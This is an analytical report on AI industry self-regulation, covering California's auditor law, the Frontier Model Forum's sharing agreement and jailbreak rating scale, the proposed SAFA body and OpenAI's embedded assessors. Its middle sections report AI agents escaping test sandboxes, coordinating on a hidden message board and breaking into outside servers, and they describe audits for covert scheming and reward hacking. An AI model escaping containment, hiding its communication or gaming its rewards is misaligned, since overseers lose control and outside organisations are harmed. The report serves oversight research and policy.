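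California has tried to give private auditors a legal role without requiring anyone to use them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, after the state senate approved the final version 37–0. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must set up a system for designating "independent verification organizations", according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). These are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. A related bill that Newsom signed the same day, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

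An auditor that wants the designation must explain its methods and show that it can manage conflicts of interest. Developers may pay the auditor at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must write procedures for suspending or removing auditors that mislead it, lose their independence or do poor work. Each designated auditor must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and funding. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

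No developer has to hire one of these organisations. If a developer does and is later sued over harm caused by its AI, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

| | Disinformation code under the DSA | EU code for general-purpose AI | California's SB 813 |
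|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | Signatories, with the Commission's guidance | Independent experts, after wide consultation | Auditors propose methods; a state agency sets criteria for auditors |
| Who checks | Auditors that the platform pays, then the Commission | The Commission, with some outside evaluation | Auditors that the developer may choose to pay |
| Benefit of taking part | May count as suitable risk reduction | Can be used to demonstrate compliance | Audit counts as evidence in court |
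| Position of those who stay out | Must reduce the risks another way | Must show other adequate means | No new duty |
| Largest fine under the law behind it | 6% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None for avoiding an audit |

An earlier version of SB 813 offered developers much more. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the state attorney general would have licensed private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model then injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the plaintiff would have had to prove otherwise. The same bodies could have withdrawn certification from models that fell short.

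That presumption would have given developers a strong reason to volunteer, but it would also have let a private body, competing for developers' business, grant protection from lawsuits. A lenient certifier could have attracted developers while making it harder for accident victims to win in court. The enacted law removes this danger, along with most of the incentive to volunteer. A developer might still want an audit to reassure customers or insurers, or to use as evidence before a jury, but it can also wait until the system exists in 2028 and see whether its competitors get audited.

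Industry rules may enter Californian law more quickly by another route. An existing state law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The state doesn't write those practices, so their content depends on what AI companies agree among themselves.

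## What the Frontier Model Forum does and has delivered

The largest American AI developers work out common safety practices in the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it on 26 July 2023, five days after seven AI companies, including these four, made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. One was to share information about AI risks across the industry and with governments. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's *Publications* page. These six companies were its only members in May 2026, so xAI, Mistral and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek were outside it.

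### Who runs it and who pays

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report* (2025), which covers the financial years 2024 and 2025, lists a board of six people, one from each member company. Four of them work in policy or public affairs, including OpenAI's head of national security policy. Chris Meserole, the executive director, runs the organisation day to day.

In their announcement, *Our purpose*, the Frontier Model Forum's founders also promised to set up an advisory board "over the coming months". The Forum still promised one, with members from academia and civil society, in a 2024 version of its *Our mission* page. By September 2026 it had removed the promise from the page, and its annual report doesn't mention a board. Outsiders therefore seem to lack even the advisory role they have at GIFCT.

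The Frontier Model Forum's operating revenue, which comes from members' fees, was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. GIFCT received slightly more in contributions in each year. If the Forum's six members paid equally, each would have paid about $500,000 in 2025, but the annual report doesn't break down the fees by company.

The organisation says it does no lobbying, but it filed five comments with US agencies between September 2024 and March 2026 and testified to a House subcommittee in June 2026. American disclosure law doesn't count comments in public proceedings or committee testimony as lobbying, so the claim is fair in the legal sense. Its no-lobbying rule keeps it out of fights over particular bills, though its members are free to lobby themselves.

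### The agreement of March 2025

Before it had a formal agreement, the Frontier Model Forum tried out information-sharing with material its members had already published. Anthropic had published several jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, and OpenAI had published reports on malicious users. The Forum made sure researchers at the other companies knew about them. Meanwhile, it spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers to define what the companies could tell one another in private. On 28 March 2025, it announced in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* that all its members had signed an agreement covering three categories of information.

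| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that could undermine a model's safety or security | Jailbreaks, tampering with training data |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it | Suspected attackers, methods of attack |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm | Help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, acting without human control |

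In a hypothetical case, a researcher at one member company finds a way of phrasing requests that makes the company's model write malicious code. The company may send the technique and some sample prompts to other members, but the public description of the agreement includes no duty to do so. A second member finds that the technique also works on its own model and trains a filter to catch it. The agreement allows this because it permits nine kinds of use, all for safety or security, including testing models, improving safeguards and planning for incidents. Using the same prompts to make its model a better programmer would break the agreement.

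The limits on use partly serve a legal purpose. Competition law restricts what rival companies may agree among themselves, and a conversation about dangerous abilities can easily become one about unreleased products. The Frontier Model Forum says its legal and technical systems keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. It has also kept the exchanges narrowly focused on dangers to national security and public safety, so a chatbot that gave bad advice to a depressed teenager would probably be out of scope.

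Of the three categories, capabilities of concern is the most demanding for members, because a company that reports a dangerous ability gives its rivals information about its own model that may be embarrassing or commercially valuable. Warning others about an attacker only involves reporting an outsider, much as GIFCT's members do when they share a hash.

### What members have shared

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* announced that members had "successfully shared" information covered by the agreement, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could help either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. In May, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026)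 reported that the first year had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". Neither document gave an example of an improvement.

Outsiders can't read the agreement, and the Frontier Model Forum has not published how many warnings members have sent, which companies sent them, how quickly the others responded or what they fixed. Some of this secrecy is sensible, since attackers could use a published jailbreak. But the number of warnings and the average time to a fix would help them little, and GIFCT publishes counts of its hashes. The figures would also expose free-riding, because at the moment a member could receive every warning and never send one without anyone outside knowing.

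As of the May brief, the organisation was still planning to let other frontier developers join a pilot and to look into sharing with governments.

### Catching companies that copy models

The best-reported case of information sharing through the Frontier Model Forum concerns unauthorized distillation, a commercial threat as well as a safety one. In distillation, a company trains a weaker "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. A company that does this against the teacher's terms of service gains some of the teacher's abilities without paying for the research behind them. On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect such attempts by Chinese competitors.

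Bloomberg relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026) repeated the story the next day but cited Bloomberg, so it isn't independent confirmation. The report is plausible, though, because the Frontier Model Forum had published an issue brief on "adversarial distillation" six weeks earlier. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China, called the arrangement "a strong first step" in *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). It described the arrangement as a plan that the companies had announced, although Bloomberg had attributed it to unnamed sources.

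This kind of cooperation is relatively easy because the suspects are outsiders and every member loses money if they succeed. It is therefore weak evidence that a member would warn its rivals about a fault in its own systems.

### Guidance on safety frameworks

By 10 September 2026 the Frontier Model Forum had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. All five reports concern safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they will manage the most severe risks. In a framework, the developer identifies the risks and sets a threshold for each, such as the point at which a model could give real help to someone planning a major cyberattack. The developer then tests its models against the thresholds and adds safeguards when a model reaches one.

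The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that every member has published a framework that covers advanced cyber threats. These frameworks are hard to credit to the Forum because its members had already promised to write frameworks in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a government summit in Seoul in May 2024. Companies outside the Forum, including xAI, made the same promise.

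The Frontier Model Forum's technical reports mostly describe current practice and let companies set their own thresholds. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) leaves open what baseline developers should use to judge how much risk a model adds. It also states that deciding which trade-offs between risks and benefits are acceptable requires "inclusive public discourse". That is a reasonable position for a trade body, but in the meantime each developer decides for itself.

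The guidance could still gain legal weight, because California requires large developers to describe how they use "industry-consensus best practices". In May 2025 the Frontier Model Forum published a brief on what it called an emerging industry consensus about when a model's biological abilities call for more testing or stronger safeguards. A developer could cite that brief to the state as the industry's standard. The Forum consulted outside biosafety experts in the working group behind the brief, but only its members sit on the board.

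An earlier brief, from March 2025, sorts the results of biological safety tests into three tiers: results for the public, results for trusted experts, and results that companies should keep private. Companies have good reasons to withhold a detailed account of what a model knows about making pathogens. But the companies' own preliminary thinking shaped the tiers, and bad results would embarrass those same companies.

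### The AI Safety Fund

The Frontier Model Forum also helps fund research. Its four founding companies set up the $12 million AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and three philanthropic organisations, including Schmidt Sciences. The first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients, an average of about $333,000. The second, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients, an average of more than $470,000.

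The two rounds total about $9.2 million. In the same annual report, Meserole claims the organisation allocated more than $10 million through its partnership with the fund. He doesn't explain the difference, but other grants or costs may account for it.

The annual report describes the work of two grantees:

- SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that combine text and images. It measures how well a model can help someone solve practical problems in laboratory work on viruses. Developers' safety teams, regulators and academics can all use it.
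- Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts for testing what models know about bacterial threats. At the time of the annual report, they were awaiting a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous.

These tests are probably the best public evidence that the Frontier Model Forum has produced something useful to non-members. A researcher who distrusts a developer's account of its model can run the Virology Capabilities Test and compare the results with that account.

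The fund has become less independent of the companies, however. The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, managed it until announcing in June 2025 that it would close, and the Frontier Model Forum then took over. The Forum now chooses the grants and answers to a board made up entirely of AI developers, whose products many of the grantees test. There is no sign that the companies have interfered, but researchers who want another grant have a reason to soften their criticism.

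### A common scale for jailbreaks

Companies and outside researchers can disagree about how serious a jailbreak is. In late 2026 the organisation released a draft method for rating those that help with cyberattacks, in the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. Assessors give a jailbreak four scores, each from zero to three:

- Capability gain is how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do with existing tools.
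- Capability scope is how wide a range of harmful tasks it opens up.
- Ease of deployment is how little skill and effort an attacker needs to use it.
- Ease of discovery is how easily someone could find it.

The first two scores measure severity and the other two measure likelihood. Together they produce a rating from low to critical, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The article compares the method with CVSS, the scale security teams use for flaws in ordinary software. Capability gain matters most and sets a floor and a ceiling for the other scores.

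The baseline for capability gain rises as widely available tools improve. A jailbreak that scored three in 2026 might score zero in 2028 because attackers could by then get the same help elsewhere. Scoring this way makes sense for a company deciding which flaw to fix first, but a falling score wouldn't mean that potential victims were any safer.

The Frontier Model Forum is accepting comments on the draft until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it before then. It plans to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. If they don't, companies and researchers will argue about the four scores instead of the overall rating. Five of the six members, all except Meta, supplied supportive statements for the release. In July Anthropic had published an early draft of its own severity scale. Tom's Hardware found the two scales strikingly similar but could not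 confirm that Anthropic had helped to write the new one.

The scale addresses only part of a complaint by outside researchers. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, by Adam Gleave and others, argues that developers listen to reports of jailbreaks but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for fixing them and don't guarantee to act. Gleave draws on his experience of leading FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers. A shared scale could settle some disputes about severity, but it doesn't set a deadline for fixing a critical jailbreak or oblige anyone to fix it.

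### The breaches of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their safety restrictions turned off. AI agents, which use tools to complete multi-step tasks, escaped the isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July. Nine days later Anthropic announced that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during similar tests. Meta also revealed that its models had reached outside networks, according to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*. Half of the Frontier Model Forum's members had therefore lost control of models in testing.

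Members could have warned one another under the 2025 agreement, which covers offensive cyber abilities and models that act autonomously. There is no public evidence that they did, though they may have exchanged details in confidence. MeriTalk's *AI Policy Groups Urge White House Investigation Into OpenAI Security Incident* reported that Anthropic began reviewing its past tests after learning what had happened at OpenAI and publicly encouraged other developers to do the same.

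The Frontier Model Forum published a brief on security practices for AI agents on 3 June, a few weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and one on agents and biological tools on 31 July. None of the titles on its publications list up to 10 September concerns the breaches, and its *FMF Information Sharing* page shows no update on the agreement after May.

Two non-profits that study AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face attack instead. OpenAI gave them limited records for six days. They found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on a hidden message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI then promised tighter limits on internet access, better isolation and more monitoring of its models' reasoning, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*.

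There is also no evidence that the Frontier Model Forum considered penalising anyone. Its annual report lists a record of safety among the criteria for joining, but describes no procedure for suspending a member that damages that record. Discipline would have been awkward because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta hold three of the six board seats.

Pressure for common controls went through the government. On 30 July a coalition of advocacy and research groups asked the Trump administration to investigate the Hugging Face breach with independent auditors. In December the White House met with companies that had signed its voluntary AI accord and set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Four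 of the six companies at the meeting belong to the Frontier Model Forum, while Nvidia and SpaceX do not. Amazon and Microsoft, which are also Forum members, were not on the White House's list.

### Sharing and reporting

The Frontier Model Forum can fairly say that policing its members was never its job. In its May brief, it distinguished information sharing, which is voluntary and continuous, from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority after a serious event. Two days later, it stated in slides of the same title, for a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

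It also argued that voluntary sharing between companies should stay separate from legally required incident reporting, because companies would tell each other less if doing so could trigger a legal duty to report. On this view, near misses and early warning signs belong in voluntary channels, and the law should define reportable incidents precisely so that minor reports don't distract from serious ones.

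Some independent experts hold similar views. Timothy Laseter of the University of Virginia's business school said the worst outcome would be companies hiding vulnerabilities because they feared punishment or a forced shutdown (Buie-Moltz, 2026, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*). He was speaking about regulation in general, not about the Frontier Model Forum.

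The argument is sound for near misses, but the attack on Hugging Face was a break-in at another company. The case for protecting voluntary sharing also depends on some other mechanism catching serious incidents. The FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress introduced on 23 July, would require advanced AI developers to report incidents and undergo independent audits. The Frontier Model Forum's members would have to file those reports, so they have an interest in a narrow definition of an incident, even if that definition is also sensible.

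Antitrust law may also have kept the organisation's role small. In *AI #188*, the blogger thezvi reads the White House accord as permission for developers to meet and agree on safety standards, but this political encouragement doesn't exempt companies from competition law. Three of the four founders already seem to want something the Frontier Model Forum doesn't provide. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working on a new body with Anthropic and Google.

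## The proposed standards authority and the outside assessors

The idea for the new body came from Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, who in July 2026 called for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before their public release. According to The Straits Times, he wrote that most of its money would probably have to come from industry, because it would need leading researchers and a lot of computing power. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that he wanted the US government to back it. It could be a partnership between government and companies or a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry. His model was FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers.

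### How the government dropped out

Two months later, the plan no longer included the government. Most public knowledge of this change comes from *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information, 24 September 2026), which relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) gives a detailed summary in Chinese.

On this account, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a body with federal oversight. The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order for it. The order stalled after Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, his counterpart at the chipmaker Nvidia, publicly opposed new controls. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes the failure to a lack of support inside the Trump administration. Both explanations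 could be true, since the administration may have listened to the two men. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government did any more. The published accounts mention no deadline and no threat of a law if they failed.

Congress was moving slowly ahead of the November elections, and President Trump had dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes". The companies apparently chose to start alone rather than wait for a government partner.

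### What the companies have confirmed

On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed only the joint work and that it came from Hassabis's idea. Three days earlier, Hassabis had publicly mentioned his proposal when he endorsed an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that called for slower AI development. The other details, including the name SAFA, the lack of government oversight, and the planned launch at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, come from The Information's unnamed sources. Many outlets repeated these details, mostly from The Information's report. Stan notes that The Next Web had not independently verified it.

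As of December 2026, SAFA is best treated as a plan, although some news aggregators have described it as already launched. OpenAI confirmed work on a body but did not confirm that it had opened, and The Information's sources said only that the companies hoped to launch it.

### What SAFA would do

According to 李, the working group has four main jobs in mind for SAFA:

- It would support outside testing of models before their release.
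- It would write rules on how developers report safety and security incidents.
- It would spell out how companies should carry out the voluntary safety promises they have already made.
- It would decide which auditors are qualified to examine AI developers.

The third job could matter a lot because companies can mean different things by the same promise. Suppose two companies have both promised to test each model for dangerous abilities "before deployment". One takes this to mean before the public can use the model, and the other before its own staff can. The second company's promise is much stronger, and SAFA could settle which meaning applies to both. The Frontier Model Forum's guidance, by contrast, mostly describes what its members already do.

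The working group has not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some testing, but some members doubt that it has the resources to test increasingly complex models. They want more tests in addition to CAISI's. The group also has not decided how the two bodies would divide the work.

Membership is also unsettled. Hassabis's proposal was about the most powerful systems, and SAFA itself would set the benchmarks for deciding which models need evaluation. The group doesn't expect Meta or many developers of open models, which anyone can download, to be in the first round. They could come under SAFA's standards later if their models become capable enough. It isn't clear what would happen if they refused, since Stan reports that SAFA's enforcement powers have not been set out.

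The group has also discussed candidates for chief executive or chair, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Joe Biden; Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state; and the investor David Friedberg. ETV Bharat reports that the companies have approached Krishnan and Prabhakar, while 李 reports that nobody had formally contacted some of the candidates.

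The two candidates for scientific adviser would bring expertise and conflicts of interest. Beth Barnes founded and runs METR, which works inside OpenAI as an outside assessor. If she advised SAFA, she could help write the qualifications that her own organisation and its competitors would have to meet. Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. Few people know how to test these models, so some overlap is hard to avoid, but SAFA would need strict rules about who decides what.

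### How FINRA works

Three things give FINRA's rules force. The first is compulsory membership. Federal law requires nearly every American firm that trades securities for the public to join, so a broker that dislikes the rules can't resign and keep trading for the public. Members fund FINRA through fees.

The second is the power to punish. If a customer complains that a broker put her retirement savings into a very risky investment, FINRA can demand the firm's records and question its employees, and refusing to cooperate is itself an offence. If it finds a breach, it can fine or suspend the firm, or expel it so that it can no longer trade for the public. It can also ban individuals from the business. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million more, partly for giving them misleading information.

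The third is a government agency that oversees it, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC approves most of FINRA's rules, inspects its work and hears appeals from firms FINRA has punished. FINRA needs this supervision because self-regulators can go easy on their largest members. In 1996 the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor had failed to police dealers who kept trading costs artificially high on the Nasdaq stock market, and made it reform. SEC review also protects members from FINRA. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the brokerage Alpine Securities through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

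If the reports are right, SAFA would start without any of the three.

| | FINRA | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Required by federal law for nearly all brokers who serve the public | Undecided, with no law requiring it |
| Rules | FINRA writes them and the SEC approves most of them | SAFA would write them |
| Inspection | FINRA examines firms and can demand records | Undecided whether SAFA would test models itself |
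| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion, bans on individuals | None announced |
| Government supervisor | The SEC | None |
| Money | Members' fees | Mostly industry money, under Hassabis's proposal |

SAFA could make up for some of this by contract. Sports leagues fine their clubs without any law that gives them the power, because the clubs agreed to the rules when they joined. AI developers could sign a similar agreement, but they could also leave SAFA and keep selling their models, whereas a football club that leaves its league loses its opponents. SAFA's strongest penalty would probably be a public statement that a company had broken its rules, unless customers, insurers or governments began to insist on its approval.

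California may do so in a limited way. Its frontier AI law already refers to "industry-consensus best practices", so a company that ignored SAFA's standards might have to explain what it did instead.

### The cartel charge

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In a blog post on 13 September, he accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them and whose interests they would protect.

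A safety standard can hurt competitors without naming them. Suppose every model above a certain ability had to pass tests that cost $20 million. A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue would spend 0.1% of it on testing each model. A developer with $100 million would spend 20%, and might decide not to build the model. Even a standard fully justified by the danger could leave the market to the companies that wrote it. Open models add a further problem, because once people have downloaded copies, the developer cannot meet a standard that requires it to monitor users or withdraw a dangerous model.

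Gomez runs a competitor, so he has an interest in the argument too. The companies can also reply that they asked for federal oversight first and turned to a private body after the White House failed to provide it. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, has called on the US government to set formal safety standards and create a regulator, which a cartel wouldn't usually do. If Meta and most open developers stay outside the first round, SAFA's founders will bear its costs first.

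The reply has some merit, but the founders would still set the threshold and could lower it later. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum had a different complaint, telling The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies to respond to public worry without solving the problem.

Zuckerberg rejects this approach. According to ETV Bharat, he thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products and no single public or private body should govern AI. His position keeps Meta out of any cartel but leaves nobody to check the company.

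### Would SAFA need an antitrust exemption?

Under American antitrust law, courts almost always treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices, as illegal. They usually judge safety standards more leniently, weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. Rules on reporting incidents or training auditors would therefore carry fairly little legal risk. An agreement to delay new models would be much riskier, since it looks like an agreement to restrict supply. Amodei's essay called for the industry to coordinate its pace, which is closer to an agreement to delay models.

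FINRA has some protection from antitrust law that SAFA would lack. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions were exempt from antitrust law because the SEC supervised them. A 2004 law limits the damages that some standards bodies have to pay, but it doesn't protect the companies that take part. It also applies only to bodies with open procedures, a balance of interests and a way to appeal, so a body in which three companies wrote the rules for everyone else might not qualify.

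Congress could pass an antitrust exemption for AI safety, but the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, has expressed doubts about giving the companies one. Doubt is reasonable, because an exemption broad enough to cover agreements about the pace of development could also cover agreements that only protect the leading companies' profits. A narrow exemption for sharing test results or reporting incidents would carry less risk.

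Without an exemption or a government supervisor, SAFA could still safely publish a company's failings. But if its members agreed to stop doing business with a company that SAFA had expelled, that company could sue them for an illegal boycott. The measures that would make SAFA most like FINRA would therefore also expose it to the most legal risk.

### Marking their own homework

Nick Clegg, the former British deputy prime minister, told a conference in Amsterdam in September that AI labs can't mark their own homework. He ran Meta's global affairs when it set up the Oversight Board, so he has seen a company try to get around this problem. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said the same month that self-regulation was not enough for AI.

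The planned system of qualified auditors partly addresses Clegg's point, because someone other than the company would assess its work. But if the companies fund SAFA and control its board, they would still choose the people who decide who qualifies as an auditor. FINRA's members also fund it, but its rules require more public than industry representatives on its board, and the SEC can overrule it. No report describes a similar requirement for SAFA's board. The founders could easily add one without a new law.

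### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI and Anthropic have also begun to let in outside assessors, which doesn't require SAFA. In his 12 September essay, Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access at Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised similar "employee-like access" the same day.

OpenAI published its own expectations for assessors ten days later. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes four areas for assessors to work on and seven principles to follow, including giving the company time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. Security researchers commonly accept such a delay because attackers can exploit a published flaw until the company fixes it. The delay makes less sense for findings about a company's conduct, which may give attackers nothing to exploit.

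On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the terms at length.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models at several stages of training, training data, test results, monitoring records | Only agreed claims, models and periods |
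| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model saved during the run, records of its training and tests, monitoring records | One training run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents | Six weeks at first |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

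In reinforcement learning, a model tries many actions and the software reinforces the ones that score well. Misbehaviour can start here, because a model may discover that cheating scores better than doing the task. METR can choose what to look for within the run and may find failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. In a footnote, OpenAI accepted that this was less than the broad survey METR had proposed in October. The two have provisionally agreed on a wider study of OpenAI's monitoring systems, but not on its scope.

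Apollo Research has the most detailed published terms. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether training rewards models for undermining human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI's own staff use the models, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that they can send their own requests to unfinished versions of a model, so they can look for when in training an unwanted behaviour appeared.

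Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaining a high score without doing what the designers wanted). The review is useful because OpenAI relies on those tests when it argues that a model is safe. OpenAI and Transluce hope to follow it with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, with access to more models.

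Goodfire is the least like an outside assessor. It will use its tools to help OpenAI's researchers find and correct faults during training, and will publish some of what it learns. thezvi compares this to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined.

### Who approves the people and the access

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams and can choose which employees they speak to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so it has a reason to be critical, but the assessors' published terms support much of its account.

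OpenAI chooses which of its employees Apollo Research may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. Transluce can speak only to researchers whom OpenAI has approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She also pointed out that none of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work.

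In a hypothetical case, an OpenAI engineer tells someone from Apollo over lunch that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If the engineer isn't on the approved list, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation continues. If the engineer is on the list, Apollo still can't publish the remark unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

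An ordinary employee could ask a colleague or search Slack. The engineer may also say nothing, knowing that the company will hear about any answer. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the stated reason was inappropriate sharing of information during outside work on safety. Whether or not the firings were fair, they make cautious employees less likely to talk.

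One of the three, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening at all, given Altman's public promise, and nobody had a good answer. The published terms fit his account, though as a dismissed employee he may have a grievance.

OpenAI has arguments for the limits. The assessors will handle some of the most valuable software in the world, and METR also assesses Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. The terms also give Apollo some important protections. OpenAI can withhold data for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it agreed not to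 do so merely because the data were unfavourable. If OpenAI asks Apollo to remove confidential details from a report, Apollo can explain how the removals affected its conclusions.

These disclosure rights may be the best part of the arrangement because they let readers learn how much an assessor was unable to check. They may already be having an effect. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's warning that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether the models can act against users. In its first months, Facebook's Oversight Board could not give a similar warning about cross-check.

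Apollo also has four months, compared with six days for the Hugging Face investigation. Mother Jones reports that the researchers in that investigation had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. The extra time will help Apollo avoid this, but only for the models and periods that OpenAI agreed to.

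thezvi points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the biggest gap in what they were asked to examine. They will study how models behave and how well tests and monitors work. If a manager overruled a safety team to meet a release date, no assessor would be responsible for finding out.

### Anthropic's promise

On paper, Anthropic's promise goes further than OpenAI's pilot because it is for permanent access. OpenAI's agreements so far run for weeks or months, and the company must agree to each extension. An assessor who needs the company's consent to return may be tempted to soften a report. Permanent access would remove some of this pressure, although a company can withdraw a voluntary promise.

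Some evidence suggests that outside review of Anthropic can produce uncomfortable results. In November METR published an assessment of how far Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own research. NPR reports that the assessment raised concern about how close leading companies are to systems that can build more powerful successors without human help, and led some people to call for new regulation. A company seeking only good publicity probably wouldn't have chosen that subject. But Anthropic promised that assessors would see what an employee sees. One published report doesn't show that they can, and the company is still free to decide what its promise means.

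### The White House accord

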